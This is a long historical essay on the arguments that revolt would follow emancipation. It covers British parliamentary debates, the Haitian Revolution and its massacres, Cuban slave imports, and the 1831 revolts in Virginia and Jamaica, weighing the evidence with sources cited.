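Buxton, the antislavery leader in the Commons, opened a debate on slavery on 15 May 1823. Opponents had warned him that merely discussing the subject would cause bloodshed in the colonies. According to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, he replied that they had said the same about every earlier proposal, and gave examples:

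- **1787:** Parliament considered letting more air into the holds of slave ships. The Duke of Chandos warned that enslaved people read the English newspapers and would rebel when they learned of it. The bill passed, in fact in 1788, and the predicted rebellion did not happen.
- **The next twenty years:** William Wilberforce campaigned in Parliament against the slave trade. By Buxton's account, West Indian planters predicted an insurrection every year, and every year they were wrong.
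- **Barbados, after 1802:** The governor, Lord Seaforth, discovered that white men had murdered enslaved people, for which the punishment was a fine of £11 4s. He asked the legislature to make such murders a capital crime. It answered that this would cause a rebellion.
- **Dominica, 1817:** Governor Maxwell reported that owners or managers were making people work in chains, including two twelve-year-old girls fastened together by the neck. A grand jury complained that his interference had unsettled enslaved people and might have "the most ruinous consequences".

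Buxton found the last two warnings absurd. He asked whether people were so fond of the cart-whip that they would rebel to keep it.

This record is a good reason to distrust the planters, who repeatedly treated massacre as certain and gave the same warning about very modest reforms. It is weaker evidence that debate carried no risk. If each debate had a one-in-twenty chance of setting off a revolt, most warnings would still have turned out wrong.

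Buxton also left out the revolt of 1816 in Barbados. It began after Wilberforce proposed a register of enslaved people to stop illegal imports and many planters denounced the register as a step towards emancipation. Henry Brougham, one of Buxton's allies, said later in the 1823 debate that the revolt had nothing to do with Parliament's discussion of the register. Alexander Baring, a banker and member of Parliament, replied that the island's governor had blamed it entirely on reports of what Parliament was doing. Wilberforce had argued in 1816 that the planters caused the revolt by talking angrily about emancipation in front of enslaved people and printing their fears in colonial newspapers. His explanation is plausible, but it still implies that news about freedom could help to start a revolt.

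Buxton claimed that the twenty years of campaigning against the slave trade had been the calmest in the history of the British West Indies. The historian Gelien Matthews (2002), in *Slave Rebellions in the Discourse of British Anti-Slavery*, agrees that revolts became less frequent after the campaign began in 1787. Jamaica had over a dozen in the eighteenth century, but no serious one between a plot in 1776 and the rising of 1831. But she argues the later revolts were more intense. Their leaders were often skilled workers who followed the news from Britain and believed they had a legal right to freedom.

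### Which risk to run

Buxton saw "imminent peril" in the colonies, and said that slavery always brought danger "in proportion to the degree of suffering". People enslaved in Jamaica knew that 800,000 Black people lived in freedom in nearby Haiti. The United States could also land an army in Jamaica and offer freedom to anyone who joined it, as Britain had done in its wars against the Americans. Buxton reasoned that enslaved people would be more willing to help an invader the worse their lives were.

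He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that ending slavery was as dangerous as keeping it, and asked whether it was not "better for us to incur peril for justice and humanity" than for slavery and cruelty.

The question works well as a tie-breaker. Anyone who agreed that slavery was unjust, as Clay and Canning did, should have preferred emancipation if the dangers were equal. But Clay thought emancipation far more dangerous, and Buxton did not say how much extra danger was acceptable for the sake of justice. Matthews describes how Buxton had struggled with this privately before agreeing to lead the campaign. Buxton asked himself how he would feel if 50,000 people died in a revolt, and decided that he would rather have one son free and the other dead than both alive in slavery. He was weighing other people's lives from the safety of England, as were Canning and the other members of Parliament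 who voted to continue slavery.

Buxton did not follow his own argument to immediate abolition, and he told the Commons that he did not want "the sudden emancipation of the negro". He proposed freeing children born after a certain date but keeping most of their parents enslaved for life, under milder laws. He thought slavery had left adults unready for freedom, though he admitted it was a vicious circle to degrade people and then use that as a reason to keep them enslaved. Heyrick thought he had conceded too much. Buxton had hoped that slavery would gradually die out, and she replied that "a natural death it never will die".

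### The revolt in Demerara

The Commons set aside Buxton's motion and adopted Canning's milder resolutions. The government then sent instructions for reform to the colonies. In August 1823, three months after the debate, thousands of people rose on the plantations along Demerara's east coast. Rumours had spread that news about slavery had arrived from England. According to one account Matthews quotes, the rebels planned to seize the guns, lock white people in the stocks overnight and send them to town in the morning. They would stay on the estates without working until the governor came to hear their complaints. This plan was closer to an armed strike than to the massacre planters had predicted.

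Planters blamed the abolitionists for the rebellion in Demerara, much as Bryan Edwards had blamed antislavery campaigners for the rising in Saint-Domingue. Matthews finds several answers in the abolitionists' writings. Zachary Macaulay, who had helped found the new Anti-Slavery Society, wrote to Buxton that if the trouble came from England at all, the government was responsible, because it had changed the abolitionists' careful proposals. The Society compared Demerara with neighbouring Berbice, which had received the same instructions. The governor of Berbice had asked a missionary to explain them to enslaved people, and the colony stayed calm.

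Buxton gave a different answer in the Commons in March 1824, on the night of Canning's *Frankenstein* speech. He said that a man who saw the mother of his children stripped and flogged, and his children sent to market, did not need to read in an English newspaper that this was unjust.

Buxton explained why people in Demerara would want to rebel, but not why they did so in August 1823, since owners had been flogging and selling people there for decades. The planters explained the timing better. The comparison with Berbice suggests that news of reform did not have to cause a revolt if officials explained it honestly, although two colonies are too few to prove this. Some abolitionists eventually conceded part of the planters' case. James Stephen, who had designed the register of enslaved people, wrote in 1830 that long and fruitless debates, even in Britain, carried some danger.

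### Grievance, opportunity and expectation

Distinguishing three causes of revolt clarifies much of this dispute. Grievance is what people suffer and resent. Opportunity is their chance of success, which depends on numbers, weapons, terrain and allies. Expectation is their belief that freedom is within reach, especially if they think someone is withholding it.

Buxton's claim that danger rises in proportion to suffering covers grievance but leaves out much else that leads to rebellion. Matthews quotes the historian James Walvin, who observed that the worst revolts in the British islands came in slavery's last years, when abolitionists were making progress, and not when slavery was at its harshest. Grievance gave people a lasting reason to rebel, while changes in opportunity and expectation help to explain when they did.

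Buxton had pointed out that New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had ended slavery, or were ending it, without violence. Baring's best objection was that Black people had little opportunity for violence in those states because very few lived there, while enslaved people outnumbered whites by at least ten to one in the West Indies. His figures were poor. He gave New York only 5,000 Black people, but the 1790 census had counted about 21,000 enslaved people there. Still, he was right that the Northern states were a weak test of what would happen in Jamaica. Buxton's example of Colombia, which had begun freeing people in the middle of a war, was somewhat better. By his figures, Black and Indigenous people made up 900,000 of its three million inhabitants.

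The table shows how each policy would probably affect the three causes.

| Policy | Grievance | Opportunity | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter slave codes | Rises | Falls | Falls, if people see no other way to freedom |
| Reform that Parliament promises but owners obstruct | Hardly changes | Hardly changes | Rises sharply |
| Reform that the government enforces | Falls | Rises a little, as people can meet and learn more freely | Rises |
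| Freedom for children only | Falls for children, but may rise for parents | Rises as the children grow up | Rises for parents |
| Immediate freedom for everyone | Falls sharply, though memories remain | Rises | Satisfied, unless freedom exists only on paper |

Defenders of the slave codes stressed the opportunity to rebel, which the codes did reduce, and tended to neglect the grievances that the codes made worse. Abolitionists stressed those grievances, which emancipation would have done the most to reduce, but tended to neglect that emancipation would also have increased the opportunity to rebel.

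### Why promising reform can be dangerous

News of reform could cross the Atlantic in weeks, but the reforms depended on colonial assemblies that planters controlled. In 1823 Canning objected to Buxton's motion because it declared slavery contrary to Christianity and the British constitution. He said enslaved people could reasonably conclude from this that they should be free at once, and then any "qualification would come too late". Charles Ellis, a Jamaican planter in the Commons, warned that the motion would "operate like a proclamation of enfranchisement". He added that if enslaved people saw Parliament trying to help them and the assemblies resisting, they would regard the assemblies as their oppressors and might not submit for long.

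Ellis was largely right about this danger, but planters like him could have reduced it by cooperating. Hansard shows how little the assemblies had done by 1826, when Canning reviewed the progress of twelve colonies. Five had accepted the ban on flogging women and four had banned the separate sale of family members. Only one had given enslaved people the right to buy their freedom. Jamaica's assembly had rejected a bill to let enslaved people testify in some cases involving whites. Yet the island's courts had recently condemned suspected rebels to death on the unsworn evidence of enslaved people, a contrast Canning called "most disgusting and most revolting".

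Even successful reforms can raise expectations faster than they reduce grievances. Once a government bans one kind of cruelty, people can see that the others are not inevitable either. Tocqueville later made this point about the French Revolution, arguing that people may patiently endure an evil they think inescapable but find it unbearable once they imagine escaping it. Reform can also provoke the people who lose power by it. Heyrick feared that the wait for emancipation would be a time of "restless perturbation", in which angry owners treated enslaved people worse.

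In the West Indies, a government could hardly avoid the problem by never mentioning freedom, because planters' own newspapers reported the debates. Once Parliament had raised enslaved people's hopes, the danger of delay became a reason to free them sooner, but it did not prove that raising those hopes had been safe. Someone who thought slavery could last for ever might still have preferred that Parliament say nothing about freedom.

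### Adding up a yearly risk

Defenders of slavery tended to compare the danger of emancipation with the danger of another year of slavery. A fairer comparison would include the danger from all the years that slavery would continue.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of a major revolt under slavery is 1 percent a year. The chance of avoiding a revolt for fifty years is then 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one is about 39 percent. Now suppose that emancipation carries a one-time risk of 20 percent, whenever it happens.

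| Policy | Chance of at least one major revolt |
|---|---|
| Free everyone now | 20% |
| Keep slavery for fifty years and free nobody | 39%, and rising after that |
| Keep slavery for fifty years, then free everyone | 52% |
| Prepare for ten years, then free everyone | 28% |
| Prepare for ten years, halving the risk of emancipation | 19% |

With these figures, keeping slavery looks safer than emancipation in any single year but is more dangerous over fifty years. Putting off emancipation is worse still, because the country runs the yearly risk first and the risk of emancipation afterwards. Gradualists have a reasonable case only if preparation lowers the second risk enough. Ten years of preparation would have to cut it from 20 percent to below about 11.5 percent.

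If emancipation instead carried a 60 percent risk, keeping slavery for fifty years would be safer by this measure. The yearly risk would also vary. It might rise as the enslaved population grew or Parliament debated reform, and fall after owners crushed a revolt. Emancipation might also bring a continuing risk rather than a one-time risk, as Tocqueville expected.

The calculation also treats every revolt as equally bad. The American mainland had two large revolts in the 120 years after Stono, a yearly chance of about 1.7 percent, but both were over within days. If Clay was right that emancipation could lead to a war of extermination, even a small chance of that war could outweigh a large chance of another revolt like Turner's. Comparing them would require estimating the deaths in each case and counting Black deaths equally with white ones, which Dew did not do when he added up the victims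 of Southern insurrections.

The reply's largest omission is the harm that slavery did even when nobody rebelled. Each year of delay in freeing people in the British West Indies was certain to keep about 800,000 of them enslaved for another year.

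## What the Haitian Revolution showed

People on both sides of the debate cited the French colony of Saint-Domingue. Slavery ended there in 1793, and in early 1804 the ruler of the new state of Haiti ordered the killing of most of the remaining French residents. Defenders of slavery often told this as one story, in which freedom led to massacre, though more than ten years separated the two events. For nearly two of those years, a French army fought to retake the colony and, as most people there came to believe, to restore slavery.

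### The rising and emancipation, 1791–1794

In 1791 Saint-Domingue had nearly 800 sugar plantations and was the world's largest producer of sugar, according to Ferrer's *Freedom's Mirror*. On the night of 22 August, enslaved people in the north began burning cane fields and buildings, and killed some of the masters and overseers. By the end of the year there were tens of thousands of rebels. They had destroyed more than a thousand sugar and coffee farms, and about 400 white colonists, roughly one in a hundred, were dead.

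The free population was already divided. White planters wanted more independence from Paris. Free people of colour, some of whom held people in slavery, wanted equal rights. In February 1791 the colonial authorities executed two of the leaders of the free people of colour and put their heads on pikes. In April 1792 France granted equality to free men of every colour, hoping they would help crush the rebellion, but it continued.

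By 1793 France was also at war with Spain and Britain. Several rebel leaders, including Toussaint Louverture, had joined the Spanish. The French commissioners in the colony badly needed soldiers, so they offered freedom in return for military service. In August they began to declare a general emancipation, which the National Convention in Paris extended to all French colonies in February 1794. Louverture switched to the French side that May with his officers, including Jean-Jacques Dessalines.

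This was the sudden emancipation of a huge majority that Canning and Dew later warned against. It also took place during a war, with no preparation, and many of the freed people had guns.

### Living with former owners

Louverture became commander-in-chief in 1797 and governor soon afterwards. Dubois (2004), in *Avengers of the New World*, explains that Louverture thought he could protect emancipation only by keeping the plantations going. He encouraged white planters who had fled the colony to return, and he forced freed people to keep working on the estates, although many had hoped for something very different.

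Some freed people did well. A man named Philipeau stayed on after emancipation to manage the indigo plantations where he had been enslaved, then bought land nearby and settled there with his wife and children. In October 1802 his former owner received a letter from her agent saying that it would be possible to "remove them" once order had returned.

These years were violent. In July 1794 Black troops in Spanish service massacred French colonists at Fort-Dauphin. In 1799 Louverture went to war with André Rigaud, whose supporters were mainly people of mixed race. Louverture won and had hundreds of prisoners executed despite having promised an amnesty. In October 1801 plantation workers in the north rebelled and killed a few hundred white people. Louverture suppressed the rising and had his own nephew, General Moïse, shot for his part in it.

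Jefferson and Clay had predicted that freed people would try to exterminate the white population. For more than eight years after emancipation they did not, although they outnumbered white people, had weapons and remembered slavery vividly. This evidence is limited because most white colonists had left by then and Louverture kept order with an army and forced labour. A gradualist could reasonably argue that these years showed the value of firm control after slavery. But most of the officers who exercised that control were Black, many of them had been enslaved, and they used it to protect white planters.

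### The French expedition of 1802

In 1801 Louverture issued a constitution that abolished slavery for ever and made him governor for life. Napoleon Bonaparte, who now ruled France, sent his brother-in-law, General Charles Leclerc, to remove him. Leclerc landed in early 1802 with about 22,000 soldiers.

Historians describe his orders differently. According to White's *Dessalines, Man and Myth*, he had secret instructions to restore slavery. Julia Gaffield, a biographer of Dessalines, says in the Liberal Currents interview *Dessalines* that the official instructions never mention slavery but that restoring it was the real purpose. Either way, people in the colony had good reason to expect slavery to be restored. Napoleon partly revoked the emancipation law in 1802, and by the next year his forces had re-enslaved most of the population of Guadeloupe, another French island.

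Leclerc told Henri Christophe, one of Louverture's generals, that he had not come to destroy liberty. Christophe surrendered in April, and Louverture and Dessalines soon followed. In June the French lured Louverture to a meeting, arrested him and shipped him to France, where he died in prison. Leclerc then began collecting the population's guns. Louverture had warned people that their rifles guaranteed their freedom, so the disarmament set off new risings. News from Guadeloupe spread them.

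Dessalines spent that summer hunting rebels for the French, and Leclerc called him the "butcher of the blacks". He changed sides in October, after becoming convinced that France meant to restore slavery. It is hard to explain his later violence purely as hatred of white people, since he had killed Black opponents as effectively.

On 7 October 1802 Leclerc wrote to Napoleon that the French must kill all the Black men and women in the mountains, sparing only children under twelve, and kill half of the Black people in the plains. *All the Devils Are Here* (Daut, 2020) quotes this letter and several witnesses to the killings. Leclerc died of yellow fever in November. *The Rochambeau Genocide* (Nessler) describes how his successor, General Rochambeau, imported hundreds of attack dogs from Cuba, burned people alive and drowned prisoners in large numbers. The French also shut Black and mixed-race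 soldiers in ships' holds filled with sulphur fumes.

The table lists some of the reported killings on both sides. The French figures are for single episodes, and nobody has a reliable total.

| Date | Killed by | Victims | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | French army | Black soldiers who resisted disarmament | 600 in one place |
| November 1802 | French army | Black and mixed-race people seized in Cap-Français | 700 or 800 drowned |
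| 1802–03 | French army | Black prisoners and suspects thrown into the sea | 200 to 1,500 at a time |
| November 1803 | Dessalines's army | Sick French soldiers left behind after the surrender | about 800 |
| February–April 1804 | Dessalines's army | French residents | usually put at 3,000 to 5,000 |

The figure of 700 or 800 drowned comes from an American merchant's description of the scene in a Philadelphia magazine in 1803, which Daut quotes. The range of 200 to 1,500 comes from Jean-Pierre Ramel, a French general who served under Rochambeau and complained about what he saw. He wrote that most of the victims were neither prisoners of war nor conspirators, and that a rumour or an ambiguous word had been enough to condemn them.

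According to Daut, about 75,000 white French people and more than 350,000 Black people died in the whole revolution. The white dead were mostly soldiers, and fever killed far more of them than the rebels did. The figure for Black deaths is probably too high, because it equals about two thirds of the colony's population in 1791. But even if the true number was much lower, the great majority of the dead were Black.

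Rochambeau's cruelty contributed to his defeat. Nessler notes that until late spring 1803 the rebel groups fought one another as much as they fought the French, and that Rochambeau's atrocities drove them to unite under Dessalines. The French surrendered that November, and Dessalines declared independence on 1 January 1804.

### The massacre of early 1804

The French national library's *Jean-Jacques Dessalines and the Independence of Haiti* dates Dessalines's first order to 29 February 1804. He ordered the arrest of French people suspected of taking part in the atrocities of Leclerc and Rochambeau. The killing went much further and lasted from February to late April. Soldiers mostly used knives and bayonets so that gunshots would not warn the next victims. At first they generally spared women, but Dessalines later ordered them to kill most of the women too.

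Local people were slow to carry out the orders. In Port-au-Prince and Cap-Français few French residents died until Dessalines arrived, and he reportedly forced unwilling men to take part. A head of state planned the massacre and had to push his subordinates into it, whereas supporters of the argument from fear imagined a mass of freed people turning on their old masters as soon as nobody restrained them.

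Dessalines spared priests, doctors and some skilled workers. He also spared British and American merchants, German settlers, and Polish soldiers who had deserted from the French army to join him. The Poles and Germans became Haitian citizens.

The usual estimate of the dead is 3,000 to 5,000. BnF thinks the number could have reached at least 2,000, while Daut speaks of a few hundred. Gaffield estimates 1,000 to 2,000 in Truthout's *Haiti’s Founding Father’s Black Revolution Was Too Radical for Thomas Jefferson*.

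Gaffield has also challenged the belief that Dessalines killed every white person in Haiti. In *Five myths about the Haitian Revolution* (Anchorage Daily News, 2021), she writes that an incomplete census from October 1804 counted over 600 white residents in one district, Gros Morne. She adds that many of the dead had served in the National Guard, a militia of planters and merchants that supported the French expedition. In *Jean-Jacques Dessalines* (2025), she notes that some French residents received Haitian citizenship, and that many of the early reports came from French and British writers who feared Haitian independence.

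She also argues that Dessalines had evidence of a continuing threat. A French general, Jean-Louis Ferrand, held the eastern part of the island with about 2,000 soldiers. He had restored slavery there and was attacking ships bound for Haiti. Haitian officials had found letters in which French residents spoke against the new government.

These findings make the killings look less like a race war and more like attacks on suspected enemies during an unfinished war. But they do not cover all the victims, since Gaffield's estimate includes landowners' families and poor French people, many of whom could not have served in any militia. The danger of invasion might have justified disarming or expelling former militiamen, but it cannot explain killing their wives and children.

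Dessalines said that he had taken revenge, and that Haitians had repaid the French "crime for crime, war for war, outrage for outrage". The Trinidadian historian C. L. R. James, who greatly admired the revolution, called the massacre "not policy but revenge". So the first premise of the argument from fear, that enslaved people had cause for revenge and the will to take it, was true of Dessalines and at least some of his followers.

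It is less clear whether the killers were avenging slavery, the recent war or both. If memories of slavery had been enough, a general massacre would have been more likely in 1793 or 1794, when those memories were freshest and more planters remained. It came instead in 1804, within months of a war in which the French had drowned prisoners by the hundred. But opportunity also differed, because freed people needed the French Republic as an ally in 1794, while no friendly power protected the French residents in 1804. The timing is therefore strong evidence that the war helped cause the massacre, but it does not rule out revenge for slavery as another motive.

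The massacre also depended on freed people having an army, as the second premise implied. A planter could argue that they could never have killed so many if France had kept them enslaved and unarmed. But without that army, France would very probably have enslaved them again in 1802.

### Edwards and the abolitionists

In a history of the rising published in 1797, the Jamaican planter Bryan Edwards blamed it chiefly on antislavery campaigners, especially a French society called the Amis des Noirs (Friends of the Blacks). According to Grant, this claim, known as the Edwards thesis, became the standard proslavery account of Haiti in the United States and remained so until the Civil War. Many slaveholders thought later revolts confirmed it. Abolitionists such as Buxton answered that the cruelty of slavery caused revolts. They could add that France's attempt to restore slavery had caused the worst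 of the violence.

Grant cites the historian David Brion Davis, who called Edwards "a man of liberal views" and thought he could accept an interracial society in a way that Jefferson could not. Edwards's thesis also has the strength of addressing the revolt's timing. Planters had brutalized enslaved people in Saint-Domingue for a century without provoking an uprising on this scale. It came two years after the French Revolution began, when people in the colony were talking about rights.

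But only a small part of the talk of liberty came from campaigners. The Amis des Noirs discussed gradual abolition, while the planters loudly demanded liberty from Paris, as University of Kentucky's *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* points out. The writer Marlés, who did not sympathize with the rebels, later blamed imprudent colonists for speaking of freedom in front of the people they enslaved. White colonists and free people of colour had also begun fighting over power before August 1791, which gave enslaved people an opening that pamphlets could not have created.

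The Edwards thesis is weakest for 1802. Abolitionists had little influence in Napoleon's France, and the war began without a campaign for new rights. People took up arms to keep a freedom they had held for almost nine years. The colony became far more dangerous once Napoleon's government turned against emancipation, when it should have become safer if agitation had been the main danger.

Abolitionists explained 1802 much better, and they also explained well why so many people joined the rising in 1791. Daut reports that Africans brought to Saint-Domingue survived only about three years on average. The abolitionists' account is less helpful in explaining why Saint-Domingue had a successful revolution when Jamaica, where conditions were also terrible, did not. France's political collapse, its war with Britain and Spain, and yellow fever all helped the rebels.

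Slavery's cruelty also cannot account for every choice that free men made afterwards. Louverture executed prisoners after defeating Rigaud, and Dessalines continued to kill French civilians after he had won. In 1805 Dessalines's army invaded the Spanish-speaking east of the island to drive out Ferrand, failed, and massacred hundreds of civilians at Moca and Santiago on its way home. Most of these victims had never owned a Haitian. Slavery and the war had made this kind of violence familiar, but the men who ordered it were still responsible.

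The historian White writes that many white observers took the executions as evidence that Black people were unprepared for freedom. The French writer Chateaubriand had already asked in 1802 who would dare to plead the cause of Black people "after the crimes they have committed". Few people argued that Rochambeau's crimes showed the French to be unfit for freedom.

### The fear spreads

Ships carried refugees and their stories from Saint-Domingue to ports across the Caribbean and the United States. By the mid-1790s many of these exiles lived in Philadelphia. They included planters who now lived on charity, free people of colour, and people whom the planters had brought with them and still treated as property, although France had abolished slavery in Saint-Domingue.

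The news alarmed slaveholders, though they disagreed about what to do. In 1797 Jefferson treated it as a reason to begin emancipation quickly. Governments in neighbouring colonies mostly chose tighter control. In *Haiti, Free Soil, and Antislavery in the Revolutionary Atlantic*, Ferrer lists bans on the entry of "French blacks", limits on the slave trade and closer surveillance of enslaved people.

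The fear lasted for generations. Before the presidential election of 1860, Roger Taney, the chief justice of the United States, wrote that he remembered "the horrors of St. Domingo" and that the vote would decide whether white Southerners faced anything similar. By then nearly seventy years had passed since the uprising, and Britain, France and Denmark had ended slavery in their own Caribbean colonies.

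### Why Cuban planters imported more people

Cuba is about fifty miles from Haiti, and its leading colonists soon became afraid. In September 1791, less than three weeks after the uprising began, the French slave ship *Deux Soeurs* reached Havana with 292 captives whom its captain had not sold in Saint-Domingue. Ferrer found that members of the city council suspected the captain of passing off captured rebels as new arrivals from Africa. They worried that these people would spread "perverse ideas" among those already enslaved in Cuba.

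That November, Francisco de Arango y Parreño, the planters' chief spokesman, urged the Spanish king to take advantage of the French colony's troubles, and in 1792 he announced that the hour of Cuba's happiness had arrived. The number of sugar mills in Havana province almost doubled in twenty years. Between 1791 and 1821, traders brought captives to Cuba at four times the rate of the previous thirty years, according to *Freedom's Mirror*, Headrick's review of Ferrer's book.

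One explanation is that the planters largely feigned their fear. Naranjo Orovio and Buscaglia argue in *Race as a weapon* that officials and planters deliberately promoted a "fear of Blacks" to justify repression, and that the threat of another Haiti was "more imagined than real". Spanish officials certainly used the fear. But Arango warned in the same 1792 report that Cuba's peace depended on the continued submission of "a beehive of barbarous men", even though he was asking for permission to import more enslaved people and could have made a better case by leaving out the danger. The councillors, too, raised their suspicions about the *Deux Soeurs* in a working meeting. This evidence suggests that the fear was at least partly real.

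Profit explains more, because each planter kept the earnings from the people he bought, while the added risk of a revolt fell on every white person in the colony. A planter who feared a revolt like Haiti's could still decide that buying twenty more captives would make little difference. If all his neighbours reasoned the same way, the danger grew for everyone.

Cuban planters also thought they could manage the danger. Spanish authorities banned trade with rebel territory, kept out most people from Hispaniola and admitted enslaved people only if they were born in Africa. They also disbanded regiments of colour and encouraged white immigration. These measures made sense under the Edwards thesis that ideas from outside caused revolts, since a colony could then safely import many more captives as long as it kept the ideas out. Abolitionists believed that slavery itself caused revolts, in which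 case every shipload made Cuba more dangerous.

The planters' gamble mostly succeeded, though the people they enslaved suffered horribly. Cuba had serious conspiracies and revolts, including one in 1812 that authorities blamed on José Antonio Aponte, a free Black carpenter. But slavery lasted there until 1886, and Cuba had no revolution like Haiti's. This is evidence against some abolitionists' claim that slavery would soon destroy any colony that kept it.

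The Cuban example is also awkward for slaveholders who said that safety had to come before everything else, because Cuban planters accepted more danger in return for sugar profits. They could still consistently argue that emancipation would be far riskier than importing more captives, but not that even a small risk was reason enough to deny other people freedom, since they were taking a risk themselves for money. The imports also gave later planters a stronger excuse for refusing emancipation, because by Clay's reasoning a larger enslaved population made it more dangerous.

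South Carolina's legislators did much the same. They had closed the state to the African slave trade in 1787 but reopened it in December 1803, a month after the French surrendered in Saint-Domingue. Traders landed roughly 40,000 captives in South Carolina before a federal ban took effect in 1808.

### Did Haiti change policy elsewhere?

Some historians doubt that Haiti had much effect on slavery in other countries. Seymour Drescher, whom Ferrer quotes, thinks its influence was mainly a matter of "symbolic discourse". A good deal of evidence supports him. No foreign government abolished slavery directly because of Haiti. When Haiti became independent, France had already restored slavery in Guadeloupe and kept it in Martinique, about three quarters of a million people were still enslaved in British colonies, and slavery was expanding in Cuba and the American South.

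If Drescher is right, Haiti cannot have been the main reason that governments kept slavery either. Slaveholders had powerful economic reasons to keep it before 1791, and they continued to cite them afterwards. They used Haiti as a frightening example in public argument, and Ferrer's evidence suggests that many of them were afraid themselves, but the fear rarely stopped them from expanding slavery when it was profitable.

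Ferrer replies to Drescher that Haiti's influence did not depend on foreign laws. Haitian leaders promised not to interfere with slavery in neighbouring countries. Outside their own island they mostly kept that promise in public, although President Alexandre Pétion quietly helped independence fighters in Spanish America. But Haiti's 1816 constitution offered residence and eventual citizenship to Africans, Indigenous people and their descendants who reached the country. In January 1817 seven enslaved sailors from Jamaica took the schooner they worked on and sailed it to southern Haiti. Their owner, James McKowen, followed them and asked Pétion to hand them back. Pétion answered that they had become Haitians when they landed, and McKowen went home without them.

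## Opposite lessons from two revolts of 1831: Virginia and Jamaica

Forty years after the rising in Saint-Domingue, enslaved people rebelled in Virginia in August 1831 and in Jamaica that December. Politicians in both Virginia and Britain thought that slavery was dangerous. Virginia's House of Delegates debated slavery for two weeks, decided to leave it alone, and then tightened the laws on Black people. The British Parliament responded to the danger by voting in 1833 to end slavery in Jamaica and most of Britain's other colonies.

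### Southampton County, August 1831

Nat Turner was an enslaved preacher who believed that God had chosen him to fight slavery. On the night of Sunday 21 August, he and a few other men began killing white families in Southampton County, near Virginia's border with North Carolina. They had killed nearly five dozen people by the middle of Monday, according to Breen's *Nat Turner's Revolt*. Mark's *Nat Turner's Rebellion* puts the white dead at 55 or more. White forces beat the rebels on Monday afternoon and scattered them on Tuesday morning. Turner hid for two months before searchers caught him, and the county hanged him on 11 November.

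Most enslaved people in the area kept out of the revolt. Nearly 2,500 enslaved people over the age of twelve lived in the parish where it took place, but Breen thinks Turner never had as many as eighty followers. Some of those followers served under armed guard, and a few enslaved people hid their owners or took up arms to defend them. When a free Black man who supported the rebels noisily pursued an enslaved messenger working for the whites, onlookers begged him to quiet down because they expected white people to come and shoot or jail them.

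They had good reason to expect it. Militiamen and local white men killed suspects without trial, tortured some and mutilated bodies. Breen estimates from letters and newspaper reports by people near the scene that they killed between 22 and about 40 Black people this way, far fewer than the 120 that other histories report. His range may be somewhat low, since some of the wounded probably died uncounted in the woods.

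General Richard Eppes, who commanded the militia, ordered the killing to stop and threatened offenders with military law. He pointed out that each death cost a neighbour valuable property. Virginia compensated owners only for people a court had condemned. The judges, mostly rich planters sitting without a jury, acquitted many suspects and asked the governor to spare others. Slaveholders' financial interests therefore helped protect the people they enslaved from other white people, though only by keeping them as property.

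### Jamaica's Baptist War

Samuel Sharpe was an enslaved man in his twenties and a deacon of the Baptist church in Montego Bay, in western Jamaica. He planned a strike in which, according to Fiddes's *Sam Sharpe and his Bible*, people on estates across some 600 square miles would sit down after Christmas and refuse to work unless their owners paid them at least half the normal wage. He organized it through prayer meetings, where recruits swore on the Bible not to work as slaves after the holiday and not to betray one another. Many of them falsely believed that the king had already freed them and that their owners were hiding the order.

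On 27 December, the evening before the strike, someone set fire to the great house on the Kensington estate, apparently without Sharpe's approval. Many people stopped work, but others burned buildings and attacked planters, and the militia and the army moved in. Estimates of how many people joined range from 20,000 (Fiddes's figure) to 60,000.

Historians agree that few white people died, but their figures for Black deaths differ. Fiddes counts about 14 white people and 186 enslaved people killed in the revolt, and more than 500 executed afterwards, including Sharpe. J. R. Ward, in a summary of his research for the Economic History Society, puts all the deaths from the suppression at around 500. Other histories give a little over 300 executions, which is compatible with Ward's total, so Fiddes's figure for executions may include people who died in the fighting.

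| | Southampton County | Western Jamaica |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels | fewer than 80 | 20,000 to 60,000 |
| White people killed | 55 to 60 | about 14 |
| Black people killed | 22 to about 40 without trial, by Breen's estimate, plus executions | roughly 500 to 700, including executions |
| Time needed to suppress it | two days | eight days to several weeks |

Turner's men killed roughly one white person for every rebel. In Jamaica, even on the lowest estimate of how many joined, about one white person died for every 1,400 rebels. If enslaved people had mainly wanted revenge, the Jamaican rebels should have killed far more people, because they controlled parts of the countryside for days. But most of them had joined a strike, so they would be expected to kill fewer people than Turner's men, who were armed and set out to kill. The two revolts show that leaders and plans mattered a great deal, and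 that a forecast based only on how much people had suffered would have been wrong about at least one of them.

### The Virginia debate

Virginians petitioned the legislature, demanding action on slavery or the free Black population. Governor John Floyd privately hoped to end slavery, according to *The January 1832 Debate on Slavery in Virginia*. Georgia and Louisiana had banned the import of enslaved people from other states, and if Virginia's owners could no longer sell people south, the state's Black population would grow faster.

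On 11 January 1832 William Goode, who supported slavery, asked the House to stop a committee from considering petitions about emancipation. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, the former president's grandson, replied with a plan for emancipation. The Nat Turner Project's *General Assembly Vote, January 12, 1832* reprints the plan, under which children born to enslaved women on or after 4 July 1840 would become the property of the state, women at eighteen and men at twenty-one. The state would hire them out until they had earned the cost of their removal from the United States. Randolph wanted Virginia's voters to decide on the plan. He warned that emancipation would come anyway, either by law or through "the bloody scenes of Southampton and St. Domingo".

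Under this plan the state would have taken charge of the first women in 1858 and the first men in July 1861, three months after the Civil War began. Owners could have avoided any loss by selling young people out of the state before the state claimed them. William Brodnax, a slaveholder who had commanded militia during Turner's revolt, doubted that the plan would free anybody. He also thought that people who expected freedom and were sold instead would have the strongest reasons to rebel.

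Brodnax called slavery a "transcendent evil" but did not think enslaved people could ever conquer Virginia. Ten determined, well-armed men, he said, could have stopped Turner at any moment. He feared a series of local massacres, after which white people would wipe out the Black population. He and other leaders had struggled to prevent indiscriminate killing after Southampton, and he thought they would fail if another revolt followed soon.

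Brodnax then set three conditions for any remedy. The state must immediately remove everyone it freed, avoid weakening property rights or lowering property values, and take nobody from an owner without the owner's consent or full payment. If no plan could meet all three, he said, he would sit down "in silent despair" and let the evil run its course. The fourth premise of the argument from fear was that self-preservation outweighs justice. Brodnax put property above both, since he preferred to risk the catastrophe he predicted rather than let the state free people without paying their owners.

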